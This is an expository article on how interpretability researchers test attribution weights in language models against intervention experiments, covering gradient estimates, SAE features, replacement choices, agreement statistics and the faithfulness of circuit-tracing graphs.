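# Testing Attribution Methods in Language Models by Intervention, from Single Tokens to Whole Turns and Long Contexts

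## What does an attribution weight claim, and why does it need a test?

An attribution method gives a numerical estimate of how much one thing contributes to another in a language model, such as a passage of the prompt to the model's answer, or one internal signal to a later one. Researchers use these estimates to explain why a model refused a request, got a sum wrong or began repeating itself late in a conversation. Many of the estimates are computed from derivatives, which describe how the model would respond to a very small change. To find out whether an estimate also holds for a change of realistic size, researchers need to make the change and run the model again.

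### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model that Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, studied, each token has a vector of 3,584 numbers at every layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds to what is already there and doesn't overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ (leaving out some rescaling) as

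$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention (Attn) copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. So anything that an early token contributes to a later one has to travel through attention.

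The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the vector space, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each of the model's activation vectors from a few active parts, called features. The SAE first computes an input value for every feature, its pre-activation. It then keeps a few of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. It multiplies each remaining value by that feature's decoder direction, a fixed vector, and adds up the results. Der and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features and a budget of 128 active ones. Many features have a readable meaning. One of theirs appears to respond to the word "design" and its inflected forms, judging by the texts that activated it most.

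An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. In the same study, the squared error of an SAE trained on single tokens was about 16 per cent of the squared size of the activations. That remainder is still part of the model's computation, so an accurate account of influence has to include it.

### Activation times gradient

Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe in French. A feature for French text and a feature for cooking may both be strong on nearly every token because the prompt activates both, even though neither affects the other. A list of active features is therefore only weak evidence that one feature affects another. As Der and colleagues write, "activation values alone do not establish causality". An attribution weight is a stronger claim that reducing feature A would, on this particular text, reduce feature B by roughly a stated amount.

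The basic weight follows from a line of algebra. Let $a$ be the activation of the source feature A, and let $f(a)$ be the pre-activation of the target feature B while everything else about the prompt stays as it is. The gradient $f'(a)$ is the slope of this function at the present value of $a$. If the function were a straight line with that slope, its value with A switched off would be

$$f(0) \approx f(a) - a\,f'(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(a) - f(0) \approx a\,f'(a).$$

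Activation times gradient thus estimates how much of B's pre-activation would disappear if A were removed. It is a first-order approximation, because it uses the slope and ignores any curvature. Before the method was used on features, *gradient × input* was already a common way to score the pixels of an image or the letters of a DNA sequence. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the change in output if the input goes to zero.

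For features the slope comes from two vectors. Raising A by one unit adds one copy of its decoder direction $d_A$ to the residual stream. Let $g$ be the gradient of B's pre-activation with respect to the stream at that spot, that is, the slope for each of its 3,584 numbers. Then

$$W_{A\to B} = a_A\,(d_A \cdot g).$$

One backward pass yields $g$ for every earlier position, so the method takes little compute. For whole conversation turns, Der and colleagues average this quantity over tokens. The target is B's pre-activation rather than its activation because a hard cut-off sets most features to zero, and just below the cut-off the activation's slope is zero however close the feature is to becoming active.

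An attribution graph combines many such weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs for single prompts. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the model's scores for possible next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each edge carries the weight from one node to another. Ameisen and colleagues built the features with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate the output of the MLPs. When computing gradients, they held the attention proportions and the other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the prompt. This makes all direct influence linear, so the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation.

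That exactness holds only inside a simplified copy of the model, made for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches the real function at one point and drifts from it as you move away. The copy also holds attention fixed, so the graph leaves out any effect a word has on where the model attends. The researchers gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They guess that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention. A reader who concluded from the small weight that the word hardly matters might well be wrong.

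### When the estimate is right and when it fails

Suppose a source has activation $a = 2$ and B's pre-activation is $1 + 0.5a$, which equals 2. The slope is 0.5 everywhere, so the weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Switching the source off lowers B's pre-activation from 2 to 1, a drop that matches the weight exactly. The estimate would be exact for a change of any size because the path is linear.

Now suppose B's pre-activation equals $a$ only up to a maximum of 1, and the source is at 3. A small change in the source leaves B at 1, so the slope is 0 and the weight is 3 × 0 = 0. But switching the source off lowers B from 1 to 0, so the source gets no credit even though it was responsible for all of B's value. This problem is called saturation. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, explains that the function goes flat, so gradients are near zero even for inputs that matter.

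The estimate can also be too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit whose output is 0 until its input passes 10, then rises one for one. At an input of 11, the output is 1 and the slope is 1. Multiplying the input by the slope gives an estimate of 11, but removing the input lowers the output by only 1.

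Redundancy is harder to catch. In another example from the same paper, an output is capped at 1, and either of two inputs is enough to bring it there. When both inputs are 1, the output's slope with respect to each is zero, so both get a weight of zero. Removing just one leaves the output at 1, so the measured effect is also zero and the weight passes the test. But removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Testing sources one at a time therefore misses the two inputs that produced the output, and only a joint intervention reveals them.

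Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for components of large models whose effects such estimates greatly understate, and traced many of them to saturation in attention. The function that turns attention scores into proportions is nearly flat when a proportion is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient can be tiny even where a realistic change would move the model's attention from one token to another. They also found that the estimates can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose that a source raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a true total of 0.5. If the estimate overstates the indirect part by 5 per cent, it gives 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true total.

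The most recent measurements are not reassuring. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the variant in which the source takes its value from a second, altered prompt and doesn't go to zero. The estimate is then the gradient times the change $\delta$, and its error splits into two pieces:

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

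Here $H$ contains the second derivatives, so the first piece measures how much the output bends in the direction of the change. Zhang and Wang found that the component alone doesn't predict this bend. The bend of the whole downstream network was between 2 and 66 times the component's local bend, and the two were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

They then compared estimates with measured effects on the five most influential components for each task. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, ran from 7 per cent for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 69 per cent for the small model Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2, one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimate, so a researcher who kept only the top twenty estimates would have discarded it. The estimate of its influence was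 more than four times too low. These figures are for attention heads and parts of the MLPs, so they can't be assumed to hold for SAE features. But they show that the size of the error depends heavily on the model and the task, so the success of an older attribution method is weak evidence that a new one will work.

### What an intervention adds

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or to the input, after which the model runs again. The resulting change in the target is the observed effect. This procedure doesn't assume linearity, so if changing the source shifts attention or saturates a later unit, the observed effect includes the consequences. The meaning of the result depends on the change chosen, such as switching the source off, replacing its value, or changing it slightly.

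Researchers use estimates because intervening on everything would take too many runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. The gradient estimate covers all of them with two forward runs and one backward pass. So researchers usually compute weights for everything, intervene on a selection, and check how closely the weights match the measured effects.

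Der and colleagues report this agreement in three ways. Spearman correlation compares rankings, measuring how consistently larger weights go with larger observed effects. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers fit a straight line, so it is sensitive to their sizes. Both run from −1 to 1. Sign agreement is the share of edges whose weight and effect have the same sign. The three statistics can give very different results, as a few invented sets of five edges show.

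| Weights of five edges | Observed effects | Spearman | Pearson | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 19, 18, 17, 1 | 20, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 100% |
| 20, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

In the top row the ranking is perfect, but the weights make four edges look about equally important when the model has one strong edge and three weak ones. These weights are good enough for picking out the strongest edge, but badly misleading about what share of an effect comes from each edge. In the second row, a single large edge raises the Pearson correlation almost to 1, although the order of the other four is exactly backwards. In the third row, both correlations are perfect even though three of the five weights have the wrong sign, because adding the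 same constant to every weight changes neither statistic.

Every weight in the last row is ten times too large, even though the row looks perfect. To catch this kind of error, Barez and colleagues recommend also reporting the average gap between weight and effect, which is 5.4 here. The gap is meaningful only if weights and effects share a scale. They don't when the intervention is a small change of standard size but the weight describes removing a whole activation, so correlation is the more sensible measure in that case.

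### Features and passages of text

So far the source has been something inside the model, but a user is more likely to ask which paragraph of their instructions produced an answer. Barez and colleagues classify this as input attribution, which concerns how inputs influence outputs and does not examine the mechanism between them. The gradient formula also works here, with a token's vector in place of a feature's activation, and it has the same problem with saturation.

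The test depends on what is being tested, though. To test an edge between two features, a researcher alters one feature's activation and measures the other's pre-activation, while to test a passage, they alter the text and measure the response. The simplest way to test a passage is text ablation, which Bau Lab describe for a single token. The researcher records the probability of the output on the full input, removes or masks the token, runs the model again and measures the drop in probability. The same procedure works for a sentence or a whole document.

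Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on the other. A paragraph can change the answer a great deal through hundreds of features, none of which has a large weight on its own. The weight between two features can also be accurate even when the second feature has no effect on what the model writes. The course notes point out a further problem with ablating text, which is that a prompt with missing words is an unnatural input. Part of the measured drop may then come from the gap itself and have little to do with what the missing words meant.

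## How is an attribution weight compared with a measured effect?

Researchers who test an attribution weight must choose what change to make to the source, how large to make it and at which tokens. They must also choose which later parts of the model may respond, what outcome to record, which edges to test and how to summarise the results. Two teams that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about identical weights. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of circuits (the parts of a model that carry out one task) and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

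### The change and its size

A source feature has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, and $g$ is again the gradient of the target's pre-activation at that spot. The slope, $d \cdot g$, is how much the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of the source's activation. Most experiments change the source in one of four ways.

| Change to the source | What the result measures | First-order estimate of the target's change |
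|---|---|---|
| Add $\varepsilon$ units of $d$ | How sensitive the target is to more of the source | $\varepsilon\,(d\cdot g)$ |
| Set the activation to zero | How much the target depends on the source being active at all | $-a\,(d\cdot g)$ |
| Set it to its mean $m$ over other inputs | How much depends on what is unusual about the source here | $(m-a)\,(d\cdot g)$ |
| Set it to its value $a'$ on one other input | How much of the difference between the two inputs passes through the source | $(a'-a)\,(d\cdot g)$ |

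Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the general rule behind all four rows. If $H$ stands for the activations, $F$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for the change, the first-order effect averaged over prompts is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The formula gives a number only after someone specifies a change. Suppose a feature is at 6, its mean is 5 and the slope is 0.5. Setting the feature to zero lowers the target by 3, setting it to its mean lowers the target by 0.5, and adding one unit raises the target by 0.5. All three numbers are correct, but none is the single measure of the feature's importance.

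Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a model component. An attention head, for example, may never output exactly zero in normal use. This is less of a concern for SAE features, since nearly all of them are zero on any given token.

Replacing a component's output with its mean over reference inputs keeps whatever those inputs have in common. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known test in which GPT-2 has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Setting a component's output to zero can remove the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with a mean over similar sentences about other people keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes Mary from John. Zeroing is therefore the better choice for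 studying why the model produces a name at all, and the mean is better for studying why it picks Mary.

The accuracy of a predicted effect also depends on the size of the change. Guo and colleagues pushed four language models along SAE decoder directions and measured the log-probability of the answer. With steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. Agreement at such small steps is close to a check that they computed the gradient correctly. They also pushed in both directions and took the difference, which cancels the second-order part of the error and makes the test easier to pass than a push in one direction. When they pushed as far as each feature's largest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that distance, most predictions were off by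 more than half. For anyone who plans to remove a feature, removing it is the better test of its weight, because accuracy for a small step is little evidence of accuracy for a larger one.

### Positions, downstream responses and the outcome

To test an edge between two single tokens, the experimenter should change the feature at the source token alone. If the feature is changed everywhere, the result also includes the effects of its other occurrences. A weight averaged over a whole turn should be tested with a change across the turn, so Der and colleagues add their vector at every token of the source turn.

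The experimenter must next choose which parts of the model may respond to the intervention. Barez and colleagues explain that circuit tracing blocks gradients through the MLPs between source and target, so each edge estimates only direct influence. Suppose the source raises the target by 3 directly and by another 2 through a feature in between. The correct edge weight is 3, but if the experimenter changes the source and lets the rest of the model run freely, the target moves by 5. The weight would look wrong even though it is right about the direct effect. To test it, the experimenter has to hold the middle feature at its original value. A measurement of the total effect should instead be compared with an estimate that includes the indirect path.

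The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort the measured effect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding their change to the model's actual activation, so the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. If they had replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, the measured effect would have included the loss of everything else the SAE had missed.

The comparison also depends on which outcome the experimenter records. For feature-to-feature edges, it can be the target's activation or its pre-activation, and these can behave very differently. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies SAEs that keep only the features with the highest pre-activations. Suppose the cut-off is 5.0 and a feature's pre-activation is 4.9, so its activation is zero. An intervention that adds 0.2 to the pre-activation raises it to 5.1,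 but the activation jumps from 0 to 5.1. An ordinary attribution graph misses this jump because it predicts changes only for features that the SAE had already selected. An experimenter who records pre-activations avoids this problem but learns less about which features will switch on.

When the outcome is the model's answer, researchers often report the effect as a percentage of some total, such as the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. This percentage can become extremely large when the total is close to zero. Miller and colleagues got scores of tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. They also got higher scores when they averaged the percentages from each prompt than when they averaged first and then computed a single percentage.

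### Agreement and error

Barez and colleagues put the comparison itself into formulas. Let $M$ be the outcome, $f_\theta(x)$ the model's output on input $x$, and $\tilde h_S$ the replacement value for the source $S$. The observed effect is

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

If $w(S,x)$ is the attribution weight and $B$ is the set of inputs that produce the behaviour of interest, then

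$$\text{EffectAgreement} = \rho_{x\sim B}\big(w(S,x),\,s(S,x)\big), \qquad \text{EffectError} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[\,|w(S,x)-s(S,x)|\,\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a Pearson or Spearman correlation.

As written, the correlation runs over inputs for one fixed source, so it measures how well the weights pick out the inputs on which that source matters most. Der and colleagues correlate over the edges of one graph, which tests whether the weights pick out the edges that matter most in one conversation. A method can pass the first test but fail the second if, for example, it overstates one feature tenfold on every input. The correlation for that feature is then perfect, but the feature ranks far too high relative to the other features.

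Agreement and error can also come apart. The algebra is easiest to see with squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)^2\big] = (\bar w-\bar s)^2 + (\sigma_w-\sigma_s)^2 + 2\,\sigma_w\sigma_s(1-r).$$

The first term is large when the weights are too high or too low on average, and the second is large when they are too spread out or too bunched together. The Pearson correlation $r$ appears only in the third term, so a method with $r = 1$ can still have a very large error, as in the earlier example where the weights were ten times too large.

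The opposite failure, a low error with a poor correlation, can happen when the effects barely vary. If three edges have weights of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 and effects of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the average error is only 0.013, but the correlation is −0.5. Even a useless method can have a low error if most edges do nothing. If 98 of 100 edges have no effect and the other two have an effect of 1, a method that assigns zero to every edge has an average error of 0.02 but finds neither of the two that matter.

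### Matching the weight to the intervention

These calculations mean little unless the weight and the measured effect refer to the same change. Under the matching principle, a weight should be judged against the intervention it approximates.

Even exact attribution weights can rank features differently from a test that adds one unit of each feature. Suppose a model is linear and each feature's weight is its activation times its slope. A feature with activation 10 and slope 0.1 has weight 1, and a feature with activation 1 and slope 0.8 has weight 0.8. Switching them off lowers the target by 1 and 0.8, which matches their weights. Adding one unit of each raises the target by 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the order. The signs of the weights and effects still agree, because an SAE feature's activation is never negative. Der and colleagues' weights include the source's activation while their test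 adds a vector of length one, so some of this mismatch is built into their comparison.

Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program to output the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that edge removes information the model needs, but swapping in the edge's value from another input changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zeroing. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on swapping, against a reference circuit defined by zeroing, and none had recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit defined by swapping and adapted the two algorithms that had worked on whole components to work on edges, as the third already did. All three then recovered the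 circuit perfectly.

The most thorough test of matching that covers a trained network comes from outside language models. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied flyvis, a recurrent network whose wiring follows the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes visual motion. It has 604 connections between types of cell, few enough to intervene on every single one. Dhawan did so in ten trained copies of the network for two behaviours. The first was the network's reading of the direction of a moving grating, and the second its reversed reading of a grating whose contrast keeps flipping. The effect of connection $j$ was the relative change in the reading $M$:

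$$e_j = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\setminus j}}{M_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The experiment either zeroed each connection's signal or replaced it with its mean over a separate set of films or its signal from the other behaviour. Dhawan kept the mean over the test film itself only as a diagnostic, because it leaked information about the stimulus. The gradient estimate for zeroing is the connection's strength times the slope. For a replacement, Dhawan also subtracted the first-order effect of the replacement signal.

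In the table, the last column gives the average number of the 20 truly strongest connections that were also among the 20 highest estimates.

| Estimate made for | Effect measured under | Spearman, moving grating | Spearman, flipping grating | True top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
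| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.279 | −0.033 | 9.6 |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.813 | 0.762 | 11.4 |

With the mean as replacement, matching raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.126 to 0.872, although the network and the first-order approximation stayed the same. A reader who saw only the correlation of 0.126 would probably conclude that gradients are useless here.

The mismatched estimates were much better at finding the strongest connections. A standard measure of this is the chance that a connection in the true top 20 gets a higher estimate than one outside it. For the mean replacement, it was 0.933 without matching and 0.970 with it. A mismatched estimate may therefore be good enough for drawing up a shortlist but nearly worthless for comparing effect sizes. When Dhawan looked only at connections in the true top 100, the correlation was still 0.132 without matching,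 against 0.783 with it, so noise among the hundreds of weak connections doesn't fully explain the low correlation.

Dhawan also tried integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from the replacement to the normal state and so should handle curvature better. They did worse than the plain gradient, with matched correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the mean. One likely reason is that the path scales all 604 connections together, while the experiment changes one at a time.

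Flyvis has no attention, no SAE features and no text, so these correlations don't estimate how well attribution performs in language models. But the reason for the low scores does carry over, because it lies in the formulas and not in anything peculiar to flies. Results in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) hint at the same problem in language models. Gradient methods that did well there when researchers swapped in values from other inputs did much less well under zeroing. Some researchers already choose tests that match their attribution method. The method in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) measures activations relative to a mean, so the main tests replace attention heads with means, and zeroing is only a robustness check.

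### How much the replacement matters in language models

Miller and colleagues first showed in 2024 how much the score depends on the way activations are replaced, using the GPT-2 circuit for the John-and-Mary task. The original analysis kept the circuit, replaced everything else with mean activations, and recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Replacing edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using values from single other prompts instead of means lowered it, and so did making the replacements at every token. In one version, the median score was well above 100 per cent.

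Later work suggests that the choice between zeroing a unit and setting it to a mean matters more when the mean is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in accuracy after each replacement. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in models from five families, including Llama and Mistral, but only at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the mean activations were almost exactly zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. GPT-2's means are often far from zero. Results from GPT-2, which was used in much of the early work on circuits, may therefore exaggerate how much the choice of replacement affects these tests in other models.

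The choice of replacement can also change the measured effect in newer models. In a small informal experiment in 2026, the experimenter looked for the attention head that drives an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words or phrases. Zeroing one head cut the feature by 57 per cent, which looked like a clear link, but setting the same head to its mean output raised the feature by 7 per cent. The two replacements agreed for another feature and a different head, where both cut the feature by about 30 per cent. These effect sizes come from a single run on artificial sequences at one layer, so they can't show how common such reversals are, but they do show that the choice of replacement can determine whether an edge seems to exist.

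The choice of replacement value often changes the size of an effect but not the broader conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) picked out the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest attributions for language tasks. Removing them lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points with values from altered inputs, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point in all three cases. The evidence that these neurons specialise in language is therefore solid, but a claim about how much the model depends on them could be off by a factor of three. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), the choice hardly mattered. Removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a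 difference well within the variation between samples.

How much of the model the experimenter replaces also matters. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), when the researchers replaced only the components they had identified, zeros, means and values from other inputs gave results within seven points of one another. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and 3 per cent with values from other inputs.

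Even with a fixed procedure, the effect of an edge varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 on the names task and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. They also looked for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about comparing years, and found 28 edges using mean replacements and 16 using values from altered prompts. The overlap they report implies that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, so here the replacement affected how many edges were found more than which edges ranked high. Other changes in method, such as combining the scores by median instead of by sum, left almost no overlap between the circuits.

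### Which edges get tested

Graphs contain too many edges to test them all, so researchers choose some. The obvious choice is the edges with the largest weights, because people will use those in an explanation. Barez and colleagues suggest selecting components "with high scores" before measuring their effects, and Der and colleagues test the 40 highest-weighted cross-layer edges in each graph.

Testing only the edges with the largest weights can reveal weights that are too large, but it misses important edges whose weights are too small. The GPT-2 attention head that Zhang and Wang found badly underestimated is a similar case. FlyHack gives a better idea of how many connections such a test would miss, because Dhawan measured all of them. The true top 20 connections for each of two behaviours in ten networks filled 400 places. Even with matching, the gradient estimate left 72 of these outside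 its own top 40, and integrated gradients left out 127, so a test confined to the top 40 estimates would have missed them.

Researchers can remedy this by also testing a random sample of the remaining edges, although a modest sample can rule out only common failures. If none of 300 randomly chosen edges has a strong effect that the attribution missed, the researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the remaining edges do. In a graph with a million edges, nearly 10,000 could still have a missed strong effect.

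Selecting the top edges also changes the correlation itself. Suppose each observed effect equals the weight plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$, and the weights have standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}}.$$

If the weights in the whole graph have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 0.89. If the selected edges all have similar weights, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation falls to 0.37 even though the typical error is the same. Statisticians call this restriction of range. FlyHack may show a mild version of it, since the matched correlation is 0.872 over all connections and 0.783 among the strongest.

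Selecting the top edges can also inflate the Pearson correlation if one of them is far larger than the rest, as in the earlier five-edge example. Pooling edges from many conversations can do the same when some conversations have larger weights and larger effects throughout, even if the ranking within each conversation is random. A difference in correlation between two methods, or between short and long conversations, may therefore come partly from how widely the tested weights are spread. To separate the effect of spread from a difference in accuracy, researchers need to report the spread and the size of the errors alongside the correlation.

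## How well do token-level feature attributions predict interventions?

Attributions between features at single tokens rank the effects of interventions fairly well when the source and target are a few layers apart and attention stays fixed. They are much worse at predicting effects many layers later. The main evidence for both points comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who tested the attribution graphs they had introduced. Each feature-to-feature edge in these graphs runs from a feature at one token to a feature at the same token or a later one.

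### How the graph is built

The method begins by replacing the model's MLPs with something easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ the reconstructed MLP output, then

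$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The encoder matrix determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices determine what it writes at each later layer.

The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. When they replaced all the MLPs with it, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it, but a model that runs on transcoder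 features alone is still a rough substitute for the original.

The graphs therefore describe the simplified copy introduced earlier, made for one prompt and with attention held fixed. The copy also adds back the transcoder's errors and fixes the denominators that the model uses to rescale its vectors, so its output matches the original model's exactly. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call this similarity in computation mechanistic faithfulness, and they measure it by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

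With everything nonlinear fixed, the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\,\ell\to\ell_t}\, e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J$ describes how fixed attention and the residual stream connect the two. This is the activation-times-gradient formula again, with $J e_t$ as the gradient and one term for each layer the source writes to.

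A source can also affect a target through other features. To put a single number on all the routes together, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total entering the same target. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$R = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I-P)^{-1} - I .$$

If a source supplies 60 per cent of a middle feature's input and the middle feature supplies 50 per cent of the target's, the path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 brings the total to 0.4. The calculation ignores signs, so it adds a path that raises the target to an equally strong path that lowers it, although the two might cancel in the model.

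### Direct edges can hardly fail

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph with constrained patching, which changes a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They compute the altered outputs once, force the model to use them throughout the range, and let the later layers respond, while holding attention at its original values. Simply adding the feature's vector at every layer risks counting its effect twice, because its output at layer 2 may already have caused part of what happens at layer 3.

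Under these conditions, a direct edge is almost impossible to refute. Suppose the graph has an edge of weight 3 from feature A to feature B. That weight is the product of what A writes, the fixed attention and what B reads. Removing A under the same fixed attention subtracts the same product, so B's pre-activation falls by 3. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this agreement is guaranteed when the range of altered layers ends at B's layer, and nearly guaranteed otherwise.

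So the informative part of the experiment comes after B. If the graph shows that B excites a feature C, and that C raises the probability of a word, then removing A should weaken C and make the word less likely. Between B and C, the signal passes through the model's original MLPs, which may respond differently from the transcoder.

### What the correlation of 0.72 measures

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph by altering the MLP outputs at the feature's layer and the next two. They recorded how much each downstream feature's activation changed, as a share of its original value. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the size of these changes averaged 0.72.

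The correlation of 0.72 is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predict that a feature will rise or fall, because influence has no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of each change to match. Influence also adds up all the paths between two features, so the correlation doesn't measure the accuracy of single edges. Some of the tested pairs have strong direct connections, for which the set-up nearly forces agreement, and these probably raise the correlation.

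Unlike many other tests, this one covers every feature in the graph, not only the top-ranked edges, so it can reveal strong effects that have little weight in the graph. In the three example prompts that the researchers plot, few pairs combine low influence with a large effect or high influence with no effect.

### Agreement falls with distance

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the local copy and the original model respond as a whole. They held attention fixed in both models and perturbed the residual stream at a single token, using a feature's encoder vector, a random direction or the effect of changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes in the two models.

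One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true changes was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions), and the squared error, normalised for size, was about 0.4. If the error is a share of the true change's squared length, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even with the best rescaling. So most of the error at this layer comes from direction, and the size of the response is roughly right.

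The discrepancies compound further downstream. The direction drifts gradually, but the researchers describe the effect on magnitude as potentially catastrophic, and worse for larger transcoders. They suspect this effect on magnitude arises because the copy's rescaling denominators are fixed. In the original model, a larger residual stream increases the denominator, which dampens the change. They summarise the results as "reasonably good predictive power for effects a few layers downstream" and much worse power many layers downstream.

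Cross-layer transcoders partly avoid this problem because they shorten the paths. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. In another example, about which country Copenhagen is in, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged them all into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does the same, the shorter graph doesn't show it.

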